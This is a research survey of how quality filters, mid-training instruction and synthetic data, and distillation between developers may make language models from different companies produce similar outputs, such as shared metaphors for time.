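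FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from Hugging Face, is the clearest example of the method. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Meta's chat model Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. The prompt used an additive scale, on which a page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, its third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and its fifth only if it is perfectly suited to teaching at school level. The researchers specified school level so that the model wouldn't favor highly technical pages.

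Running a model of that size on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier, a linear regression on page embeddings, to predict the larger model's scores. They trained it on 410,000 of the scored pages and checked it on the other 50,000. They then dropped every page with a rounded score below 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the text. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

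The filter for DCLM, the dataset introduced in *DataComp-LM*, is a classifier trained, without any scoring by a chat model, to distinguish about 200,000 good examples from the same number of ordinary web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, describe these examples as mostly GPT-4 conversations. A page therefore scores well if its words and word pairs are more typical of these examples than of ordinary web pages. The DCLM researchers kept the top 10% of pages.

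Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe Nvidia's dataset in *Nemotron-CC*. They had two other chat models, Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B, score the same 460,000 pages that Llama had scored. They trained a classifier on each model's scores and added DCLM's classifier as a third. Each classifier sorted the pages into 20 tiers, and a page's final tier was the highest of its three. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier because of licensing concerns about its Llama 3 annotations.

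For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built on DCLM's method. They added UltraChat and WildChat to the examples of good text, which brought in more answers from OpenAI's models. They then divided the web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers. In one example, they leave out the bottom 40% of pages and include each page in the top 5% seven times.

| | Standard for a good page | Text kept | Benchmark result |
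|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3's scores for educational value | 9% of tokens | MMLU 33% → 37%, ARC 46% → 57%, compared with FineWeb |
| DCLM | Resemblance to OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% of pages | 3.5 points higher on CORE than with Wikipedia, books and similar text as the good examples |
| Nemotron-CC | Highest rating from three classifiers | All quality levels, about 25% of it rated high | MMLU 5.6 points above DCLM for the best subset |
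| Olmo 3 | Resemblance to DCLM's examples, UltraChat and WildChat | About a third of pages left after deduplication | Better than a flat cutoff when data is limited |

MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, ARC consists of school science questions, and CORE is an average over 22 tests. Nemotron-CC's best subset includes questions and answers that a language model wrote from the selected pages, so its gain doesn't come from the classifiers alone.

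Other developers have borrowed these standards or built similar ones. The classifier for *MiniCPM4* (2025) was also trained on OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five, along with textbook-style text generated by a language model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports trying both the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers. *Gaperon* (2025) trained its own classifier for its English-French models, using synthetic labels of low, medium and high quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that Meta and Microsoft used synthetic data to build educational classifiers for Llama 3 and Phi-3, although neither company released the resulting pretraining data.

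### How a filter narrows a corpus

A filter can greatly change the makeup of a corpus even if it passes only a minority of the pages it favors. Suppose explanatory prose, the style of textbooks and encyclopedias, makes up 20% of the web, and a classifier passes 30% of these pages and 5% of all others. The explanatory pages that pass then make up 6% of the web (0.20 × 0.30), and the other pages that pass make up 4% (0.80 × 0.05). The developer therefore keeps 10% of the web, and 60% of what it keeps is explanatory prose.

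Suppose two developers apply this filter to separate halves of the web, so that they share no pages. If we draw one page from each developer's data, the chance that both are explanatory is 4% before filtering and 36% after it. But if the second developer's filter favors another kind of writing just as strongly, only 10% of that developer's pages will be explanatory, and the chance that both pages are explanatory will be 6%. The effect on similarity depends on whether the two filters favor the same kind of writing.

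### What the filters leave out

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters based on reference text such as Wikipedia tended to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Lucy and colleagues reported in 2024 that quality filters often exclude particular communities and topics.

Newer filters also clearly select for certain kinds of text. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu contains more pages about education, history and culture, and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu is better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American English.

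*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters, including quality classifiers, language filters and toxicity filters. Thirteen were more likely to remove web pages in African American Language than pages in White Mainstream English. Two of the other three had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so formal reference material doesn't always produce this bias. The exact differences are uncertain because another classifier identified the dialects.

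A web page's style can affect its quality score even when its information stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a Qwen model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their content. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from Nvidia's two classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages rose from a score of 2 or lower to one that passed a threshold of 3. In a further test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas.

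The three classifiers learned from the judgments of chat models from Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, yet all three gave high scores to the same encyclopedic style. This is some of the best evidence that filters from different developers could favor the same style. The FineWeb-Edu prompt treats disorganized writing as a weakness, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to score 100 pages with the same prompt. On average, people scored the pages 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. However, the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

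### Whether different classifiers pick the same pages

Classifiers that apply the same written standard agree closely, even when they learn from different chat models. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) gave the FineWeb-Edu prompt to chat models from Google, Mistral and Meta, then trained a classifier on each model's scores. The classifier trained on scores from Google's Gemma gave higher scores than the others, but all three ranked pages in much the same order, with rank correlations above 0.87. All three use the same embedding model, which probably accounts for part of the agreement.

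Classifiers with different standards agree much less. Su and colleagues applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that either classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%. DCLM's classifier picked 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's picked. In a related test, DCLM's classifier rated 11% of all text as high quality, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

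A rank correlation of 0.87 implies far more overlap than that. If the scores follow a bell curve and each classifier keeps its top 10%, the two selections will share about two thirds of their pages. The choice of prompt or example text therefore seems to matter more than which company's chat model judges the pages. Developers are likely to select similar pages if they reuse the FineWeb-Edu prompt, as *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) does for other languages, but may not if they write their own.

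Two filters can keep mostly different pages but still favor similar kinds of writing. Wettig and colleagues labeled web pages by topic and format, and found that both filters increased the share of pages about science, health, history and politics. Both also favored knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. But DCLM's filter kept far more comment sections, creative writing, and pages about entertainment and games, so models trained on the two selections would see different amounts of fiction.

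DCLM's good examples consist largely of a chat model's answers, so it is tempting to conclude that the filter makes web data resemble chatbot conversations. Nait Saada and colleagues give a reason for doubt. A classifier of this type ranks a page by the ratio

p_good(page) / p_web(page),

where the numerator is how likely the page is among the good examples and the denominator is how likely it is on the ordinary web. A page can score well because it is very unlike the ordinary web, even if it isn't typical of the good examples.

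They tested this with 350-million-parameter models and several sets of good examples, including DCLM's combination. As the filter became stricter, the models generally scored better on ARC's easier questions. For every set except one made from ARC's own questions, the models' ability to predict the good examples improved at first but then declined. Strict filtering can therefore make a corpus less like the examples that define quality for the classifier.

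Nait Saada and colleagues also found that the top-scoring pages from different classifiers moved towards benchmark questions in a two-dimensional map of their embeddings. Such a map omits most of the detail in the embeddings, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC all chose their filters or thresholds using results from benchmarks that included MMLU and ARC. Developers could therefore end up with similar data because they used the same tests, even if their classifiers were trained on unrelated sources.

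### Combining filters and keeping more pages

Nvidia combined three classifiers partly to avoid the narrowness of any one of them. Together they rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 8% to 14% for single classifiers. Models trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4 on benchmarks, about the same as the 58.0 to 59.0 for models trained on a single classifier's selection. A developer can therefore include more kinds of good pages with little or no loss in performance.

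Developers can also set the mix of topics and formats separately and use the quality filter only within each category. Wettig and colleagues found that this raised average benchmark accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2% for FineWeb-Edu's filter and from 55.1% to 56.1% for DCLM's. It also corrected some of the filters' weaknesses, such as FineWeb-Edu's poor results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Wettig and colleagues chose the proportions they expected to work best on MMLU and HellaSwag, and used the same target for both filters. If two companies did the same, their data would become more alike in topic and format. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also chose the mix by benchmark performance, and the resulting mix had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software. But the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Optimizing for MMLU favors science and academic writing, while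 optimizing for HellaSwag favors tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion.

Some recent work favors keeping more text. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters mainly to remove bad pages, not to select a tiny set of excellent ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that training for long enough on an unfiltered pool gave better results than training on any filtered version of it, provided the model was large enough. Larger models reached that point sooner, while a 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of reaching it. If this holds at commercial scale, the largest developers have less reason to filter strictly.

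The evidence differs where text is scarcer. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained for several passes over a small, strictly filtered dataset consistently outperformed models trained for one pass over a larger, less filtered one.

Many developers may settle on something in between. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes sorting pages into 20 tiers and repeating the better ones more often, as Ettinger and colleagues did. This keeps more pages than a 10% cutoff, but the favored pages can still make up much of the training text. In the Olmo 3 example, if every page between the bottom 40% and the top 5% appeared once, the top 5%, repeated seven times, would supply 39% of the text.

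### From similar pages to similar answers

These studies mostly judge filters by benchmark scores or by how well a model predicts text. There seems to be no published test of whether filtering makes different developers' models answer open-ended requests more similarly. Such a test could use DataDecide, the Allen Institute's suite of small models trained on different corpora, or the models Hugging Face released from its FineWeb experiments.

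One could compare a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with one trained on DCLM, and compare two models trained on separate unfiltered samples of the web. If similar filters cause agreement, the first pair should produce matching metaphors more often than the second. Each corpus would need several training runs with different random seeds to rule out chance differences.

The size of any effect is hard to predict, because a model's answer depends on the prompt as well as on how common each register is in its training data. Filters change the proportions of the registers, but they also select among pages with the same topic and format. If they changed only the proportions, a good enough model continuing a textbook would still write as textbooks do. Wettig and colleagues trained models on data that matched each filtered dataset's mix of topics and formats, but they chose the pages within each category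 at random. For FineWeb-Edu, matching the mix reproduced 84% of the benchmark gain but less than a third of the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out text. Most of the change in the text therefore came from which pages the filter chose within each category. That selection may have changed the metaphors in the text, but nobody has counted them.

A simple calculation suggests that favoring one register wouldn't be enough to explain how often models choose the river. In the earlier example, filtering raised explanatory prose from 20% to 60% of a corpus. Suppose that half the metaphors for time in explanatory prose use a river, compared with a fifth in other text, and that metaphors are equally common in both. The river's overall share would rise from 26% to 38%, and two models that reproduced these frequencies would both answer "river" 14% of the time, up from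 7%. Even if the filter removed everything except explanatory prose, this rate would reach only 25%, compared with about 65% for the newer commercial models, so some further narrowing would have to account for the difference.

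## Instruction and synthetic data inside base models

Some of that narrowing could begin before post-training, because many developers now train the base model on instructions, exam questions and text written by other models. Earlier sections used base models as evidence of what a model learns from the web, which is weaker evidence if the base model has already learned from assistant-style answers.

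### The last part of base-model training

The learning rate controls how far each batch of text moves a model's weights. Developers usually keep it high for much of pretraining, then lower it so that the weights settle. Many change the data at the same time, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that developers commonly add high-quality data while the rate is falling fastest. Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes a 300-billion-token stage of this kind, which included code, mathematics, selected pretraining text and synthetic samples. Tencent also moved "a substantial portion of instruction-following data" into this stage.

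Ettinger and colleagues give two reasons for holding such data back until late in the training of Olmo 3. The datasets are too small to make much difference among six trillion tokens. They also affect benchmark scores so strongly that they would obscure comparisons between other data sources. It is less clear whether the end of training is the best place for them. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) notes that developers change the data and the learning rate together without having shown that this is optimal. It cites a report on Microsoft's Phi models as another example of late training on selected data.

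Olmo 3 has the most fully documented mix. These are the shares of its 100 billion mid-training tokens.

| Kind of text | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | New problems modeled on a benchmark's training set |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% | Reddit discussions turned into multiple-choice questions |
| Synthetic Python code | 10.0% | Public code that a model rewrote |
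| Synthetic reasoning traces | 8.3% | Problems solved step by step |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1% | The Flan and Tulu 3 collections |
| Web pages | 27.4% | Common Crawl pages in the top 10% for quality |
| Other code | 10.0% | Educational code from GitHub |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% | Scientific papers |

The first five rows, which Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, make up 57.5% of the mix. Questions with answers, reasoning traces and instructions account for 28.3%, and some of the mathematics data is also problems with solutions.

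Instruction data is only about 0.1% of the Olmo 3 base model's training data, but it is a lot by the standards of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Olmo 3's mid-training mix has 6.1 billion tokens of it. For comparison, Šekrst (2026) estimates in *Who Put the I in AI?* that the SFT data for Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, came to 0.65 billion tokens. Most of the instruction data in Olmo 3's mix is Flan's language tasks, but 1.1 billion tokens come from data the Allen Institute assembled for Tulu 3's SFT. The Olmo 3 base model had therefore trained on a good deal of assistant-style text before its own SFT.

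Olmo 3's base model had already trained on examples from the pool used to fine-tune Tulu 3, so the two models in the stage-by-stage comparison are even less independent than the overlap in their post-training data suggests.

### What other developers disclose

Alibaba used far more data of this kind for Qwen3, but says less about its composition. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained the models on about 36 trillion tokens. After a general stage of more than 30 trillion, it raised the proportions of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data for another 5 trillion and lowered the learning rate faster. That stage is about 14% of the total, compared with less than 2% for Olmo 3's mid-training. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to write "trillions" of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The report doesn't give the share of the training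 text that these models wrote, but even two trillion tokens would be more than 5%.

Nvidia regularly includes instruction data in pretraining. *Nemotron-H* (2025) lists synthetic SFT-style data as one of seven categories of pretraining data, alongside web pages, Wikipedia and academic text. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divide the SFT-style data into general, scientific and coding examples, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds datasets focused on reasoning. The data released with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes synthetic pretraining sets on law, factual recall and "moral scenarios", which is also the name of a subject in the MMLU benchmark. Other developers can reuse such datasets, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes reusing an earlier one from Nvidia.

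Developers also have models rewrite ordinary web pages. Two of the five groups of web data in Nemotron 3 Super's mix are synthetic text generated from filtered pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a mix of 20 trillion, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. If all the synthetic tokens went into the mix, they made up about 40% of the training text.

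When a model rewrites a page, it can keep the facts but lose the author's phrasing. If one model rewrites millions of pages, its phrasing and metaphors could replace those of many writers. How often metaphors are replaced is unknown, and it probably depends heavily on the prompt. A model told to turn a page into exam questions will presumably drop most of the figurative language, whereas one told to rephrase each sentence might keep it.

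*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more restrained approach. Meta used small amounts of high-quality code and mathematical data at the end of pretraining and left out the training sets of common benchmarks. Llama 3.1 may therefore be closer to a model of web text than Olmo 3 or Qwen3 is, though the paper doesn't rule out assistant-style text elsewhere in the data.

### Why developers do it

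The gains on benchmarks can be large. To test a dataset with little compute, Ettinger and colleagues continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion tokens of web text. They usually compared the result with a model that had continued on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In such a comparison, the questions made from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on the math test GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. Math web pages rewritten by a model raised the GSM8K score by 27.4 points compared with the model before this extra training.

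They also ran 100-billion-token versions of mid-training with and without the instruction data and reasoning traces. Including this data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and no category got worse. Nvidia also found a gain in an 8-billion-parameter trial, where training on a varied mix and then on mainly high-quality sources beat a random order by 3.4%. Adding the synthetic legal data to a small Nemotron model raised its score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

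The benefit may shrink as models grow. When Meta tried annealing on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Developers still use synthetic data in large models, such as the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Olmo 3's developers also wanted to prepare the model for post-training. They gave candidate base models a quick round of SFT and chose the data mix partly by how well the resulting assistants performed. If other companies do the same, their base models could become more alike in how they respond to requests, even with different datasets. None of these tests measured how much the models' answers to open-ended requests varied.

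### What a base model can still tell us

Fortier, Chen and West found that base models from Meta, the Allen Institute and Alibaba most often used the same metaphors for doubt and language. This is still good evidence that the agreement existed before post-training, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement came from web text, because the training data for at least two of the three base models also included instructions with answers.

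Mid-training probably didn't supply many of the metaphors directly. Most of Olmo 3's mix is mathematics, code, exam questions and web pages, and the conversational Tulu 3 data makes up only 1.1%. More plausibly, mid-training taught the model to respond to requests as an assistant would. Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows that a small amount of such training can bring out a strong favorite that the examples never mention.

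The gap between a base model and its aligned version may therefore understate the effect of instruction data. Karouzos and colleagues started their diversity measurements from a base model that had already been through mid-training and a further stage for long documents. The average distance between its answers was 0.32, and post-training reduced this to 0.12 in the finished reasoning model, a loss of about 62%. If the distance had been 0.40 before mid-training (a hypothetical figure), the total loss would be 70%, and more than a quarter of it would have occurred before the base model was measured. Mid-training could instead have made the answers more varied, in which case the published gap would overstate the combined effect.

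The same caution applies to the RL-Zero models, which kept most of the base model's diversity. They had no separate SFT stage, but their base model had already trained on SFT-style examples and billions of tokens of reasoning traces, which Ettinger and colleagues included partly to prepare for these models. The result shows that reinforcement learning removed little of the variety remaining in that base model, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do to a model trained only on ordinary text.

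Whether the agreement comes from pretraining or post-training is partly a matter of definition. If a shared metaphor came from instruction data in mid-training, it would count as pretraining by date but as post-training by the kind of data it came from. A developer who wanted more varied answers would care about the kind of data, because changing the later SFT set would leave the earlier examples in place.

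### Signs that base models already act like assistants

Some base models answer questions without being prompted to act as assistants. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each output tried to answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried every time. Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek models tried more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate without such a prompt, so the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model".

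Two Qwen2.5 models specialized in mathematics also performed best when given only the question. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.2% on five tests with the question alone, compared with 23.8% when the prompt included four worked examples. Alibaba had included question-and-answer data from chat models in the pretraining data for both. Liu, Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the training text joined each question directly to its answer, which would explain why extra wording lowered the scores. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes strong instruction-following in Qwen2.5 base models.

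Fortier and colleagues noticed something similar with metaphors. Qwen3 needed less guidance than the other base models before its answers became alike, "possibly reflecting greater exposure to instruct-like samples during pretraining". Alibaba's description of its data makes that explanation plausible, but Qwen3 also differs from the other two models in the amount of text, the languages covered and many other ways. Olmo 3 had instruction data too, so the presence of such data alone can't explain why Qwen3 needed less guidance. The amount of instruction data might, but Alibaba hasn't published it.

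A base model that fails on a chat prompt may still have been trained on conversations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the smallest Qwen3 base model it tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced gibberish when prompts contained the markers that separate turns in a chat. The paper infers that the chat format comes from post-training. That may be true of the markers, but Olmo 3 shows how a model can learn from conversations without them. When Ettinger and colleagues left the markers in the Tulu 3 data, the model began printing them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. They replaced the markers with blank lines and kept the conversations.

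Other findings count against the idea that base models are turning into assistants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that newer Qwen base models matched people's behavior in experiments better than older ones did. The gap between base and instruction-tuned versions also widened, from an average effect size of 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The gap would probably have shrunk if instruction data had made the base models behave much like their aligned versions. However, matching human behavior isn't the same as giving varied answers, and post-training also changed between generations.

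A helpful manner could also come from people's writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of aligned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that corresponds to the assistant character. Pushing the base models along it made them describe themselves as helpful kinds of people, and the association with being an AI seemed to come later, in post-training. This suggests that a base model can have something like an assistant to draw on without training on chatbot conversations, although nobody can rule out such text in these two models' training data.

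Older models avoid some of the uncertainty. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) includes OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model because recent ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have learned from other models' outputs. But an older model usually also differs from recent ones in size and ability, so a difference in its answers could have several causes.

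### A trace through mid-training

Šekrst comes closest to a before-and-after test, but measured how models describe themselves rather than how varied their answers are. Šekrst tracked the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through 24 checkpoints from pretraining and eight from mid-training, then through SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and the finished model. The probability that the model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" stayed near zero throughout base-model training, ending at 0.0013, then jumped to 0.246 after SFT. At the same stage, the share of longer continuations in which the model spoke as an AI in the first person rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

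The training data explains the jump well. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a version of Dolma used as a proxy for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the SFT data. At least this habit came from SFT, after trillions of tokens of pretraining had not produced it.

The flat line through mid-training may not hold for newer models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists Flan, Wikipedia, mathematics and question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange among the sources for that stage, and none of these is likely to contain an assistant describing itself. Olmo 3's mix, however, has 1.1 billion tokens from Tulu 3, the same family of data in which Šekrst found the phrase so often. If the phrase is as common in those tokens, it would appear nearly 3,000 times, or about 29 times per billion tokens of the whole mix, roughly a hundred times the rate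 in Dolma. Repeating the measurement on Olmo 3 might well show a rise before SFT.

A checkpoint from before mid-training has also been trained on some chatbot text. OLMo 2 began to produce occasional first-person statements as an AI within its first 147 billion tokens, mostly when asked to continue a story about a chatbot. Pythia, an older model whose training text predates ChatGPT, did so in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, all of them accidental. The Pythia model was less than half the size of OLMo 2, but the difference is consistent with the web now containing a lot of writing by and about chatbots.

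### The missing measurement

Testing whether mid-training narrows open-ended answers would require measuring the diversity of one model's answers in the same way at the end of ordinary pretraining, after mid-training and after SFT. Olmo 3 is the obvious candidate because its intermediate models are public. Existing studies start too late to test this. Karouzos and colleagues begin with the finished base model, as does *"I've Seen How This Goes"* (2026), which found that the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's answers fell at SFT, again at DPO and again after reinforcement learning. That study's measure would suit the test because it uses a language model to process a set of answers in sequence and calculate how surprising each new one is given the others. Adding a checkpoint from before mid-training to either study would provide the missing comparison.

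The prompt would have to stay the same throughout. When Šekrst removed the chat markers from the prompts for the finished OLMo 2 model, the share of continuations with first-person AI statements fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. If a test used plain text for the base models and chat markers after SFT, this effect of formatting could look like an effect of training. Running the SFT model with and without chat markers would show how much the format contributes.

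Mid-training also makes models better at answering, so researchers should count only valid answers, as in other comparisons with base models. They should also measure the probability each checkpoint assigns to a fixed list of metaphors.

The test needs a control because the learning rate falls while the data changes. Researchers could train two copies of the same pretrained checkpoint with the same learning rates, one on the full mid-training mix and the other on web text alone.

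| Result | Likely source of the similarity |
|---|---|
| Answers are already alike before mid-training | Ordinary pretraining text |
| Similarity rises with the full mix but not with web text alone | Synthetic or instruction-like data |
| Similarity rises equally in both copies | The falling learning rate or further training on web text |
| Similarity rises only at SFT | SFT, which may either add a favorite or bring out an existing one |

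This experiment would take far less compute than pretraining two models from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 7,700 tokens per second on each processor. At that speed, a 10-billion-token run takes about 360 processor-hours, so a university group could do several with different random seeds. Ettinger and colleagues also did two 100-billion-token runs, one with instruction and reasoning data and one without. It would be even more informative if someone tested those models on open-ended requests instead of benchmarks.

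One model's checkpoints can show only when its outputs become repetitive. Studying convergence between developers would require a second model family with a checkpoint from before mid-training, and the same list of metaphors for both. Olmo 3 alone could still help explain why its base model and Qwen3's both favored the thief as a metaphor for time. Qwen models generated some of Olmo 3's mid-training data, but if Olmo 3 already favored the thief before mid-training, that synthetic data can't be the source of the preference.

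## One developer's model outputs in another developer's training data

Qwen models generated some of Olmo 3's training data, so similarities between their outputs may come from that data. This could happen even if the two developers collected different web pages and rewarded different answers, so it doesn't fit neatly under either shared pretraining data or post-training. A developer can train directly on a rival model's answers, use a synthetic dataset that someone else made with a popular model, or collect AI-written pages when crawling the web.

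### Training on a rival's answers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation (training one model on another's outputs) a legitimate and widely used method, which developers routinely apply to their own models to make cheaper versions.

Two developers who distill from the same teacher model train their models towards the same distribution, as they would if they shared any other training text. If the teacher compares time to a river in 80% of its answers to a given prompt, two students that learned perfectly would both make that comparison in 64% of paired answers.

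DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated all the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Olmo 3's reasoning version. Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss of diversity at this stage. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American developer Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began its SFT with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download the three models that supplied this training data.

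Companies with closed models say that rivals also distill those models without permission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of this in February 2026, according to the legal news site Lawfare. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

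Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers distillation alongside cyberattacks and fraud. The radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic now attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, starting in May. This period overlaps with the earlier one, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

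Some of these claims are disputed. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Global Times*, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to say whether Moonshot had distilled an earlier model from OpenAI's models. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't show how common the practice is in China.

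The alleged amounts are large enough to affect a model's outputs. The 151 million exchanges are nearly 70 times the number of SFT examples for Olmo 3's direct version. But nobody outside Alibaba knows how many the company trained on, if any, or what they were about. Their subject matters because training on millions of programming solutions might have little effect on a model's metaphors.

These accusations also can't explain why models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agree on the river, because the companies are accusing Chinese developers, not one another.

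### Public datasets of model answers

A developer can train on a rival model's answers without querying the model, because other people have published large collections of them. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used GPT models' answers both to fine-tune the direct version and to train the classifier that selected web pages for training. OpenAI's early decisions about how a chatbot should sound have therefore influenced models it didn't help build.

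Sun and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma base models became hard to tell apart after fine-tuning on the same ChatGPT conversations. This is the best causal evidence so far, although it concerns style more than ideas.

### AI-written pages on the web

Developers may collect AI-written web pages without knowing it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, examined published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They found that developers tend to reuse older training data and add newly collected web text for each new model. If the new pages include text from many companies' chatbots, each developer trains partly on its rivals' outputs.

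The amount of model output in training data is hard to estimate. Vu and colleagues cite a finding that AI models generated up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. That is the top of a range, and people can easily paste a chatbot's reply into a question-and-answer site, so the share for the whole web could be very different.

Researchers usually make such estimates with a classifier that labels text as human or AI-written, and its mistakes can distort the result. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of AI-written pages and 5% of human-written ones. If 2% of pages are AI-written, it will flag 6.7% of all pages. If it flags 40% of the pages on another site, the true share is about 41%, or about 29% if it wrongly flags 20% of the human-written pages there instead of 5%. Pages that a person drafted and a chatbot polished don't fit either label.

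The AI-written share of training text also differs from the AI-written share of new pages, because developers train on older pages too and filter their data. If AI models wrote 40% of recent pages and recent pages made up a quarter of a developer's web data, the AI-written share would be 10%. Filtering could then lower that share, or raise it if the quality classifier gave higher scores to text that resembles chatbot answers.

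If chatbots wrote 10% of the metaphors for time in a model's training data, they would have only a modest effect on overall frequencies. For example, if people used a river in 30% of their metaphors and chatbots did so in 80% of theirs, the combined figure would be 35%. But a small share can matter much more when the prompt resembles a chatbot conversation. Suppose chatbots wrote 1% of the metaphors, and half of theirs followed an assistant's greeting, compared with one in 10,000 of those written by people. Chatbots would then have written 98% of the metaphors that follow such a greeting.

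Even if chatbots wrote very little of the pretraining text, the greeting in Fortier and colleagues' prompts could have led the base models to produce mostly what they had learned from chatbot-written text.

### What happens when models train on each other

Vu and colleagues tested mutual training directly, using three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned one copy on grade-school math and the other two on different sets of science questions. Over 15 rounds, the models completed prompts from these sets, and the researchers pooled the completions. Each model then trained on a mixture of its own questions, text from books and the pooled completions.

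Without the pool, one model had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of around 3 on another model's task, compared with around 2 for the model that specialized in it. When the pool made up half of the training data, the first model's loss fell to around 2. Vu and colleagues conclude that learning from other models can teach a model things missing from its own data but also make the models' performance more uniform.

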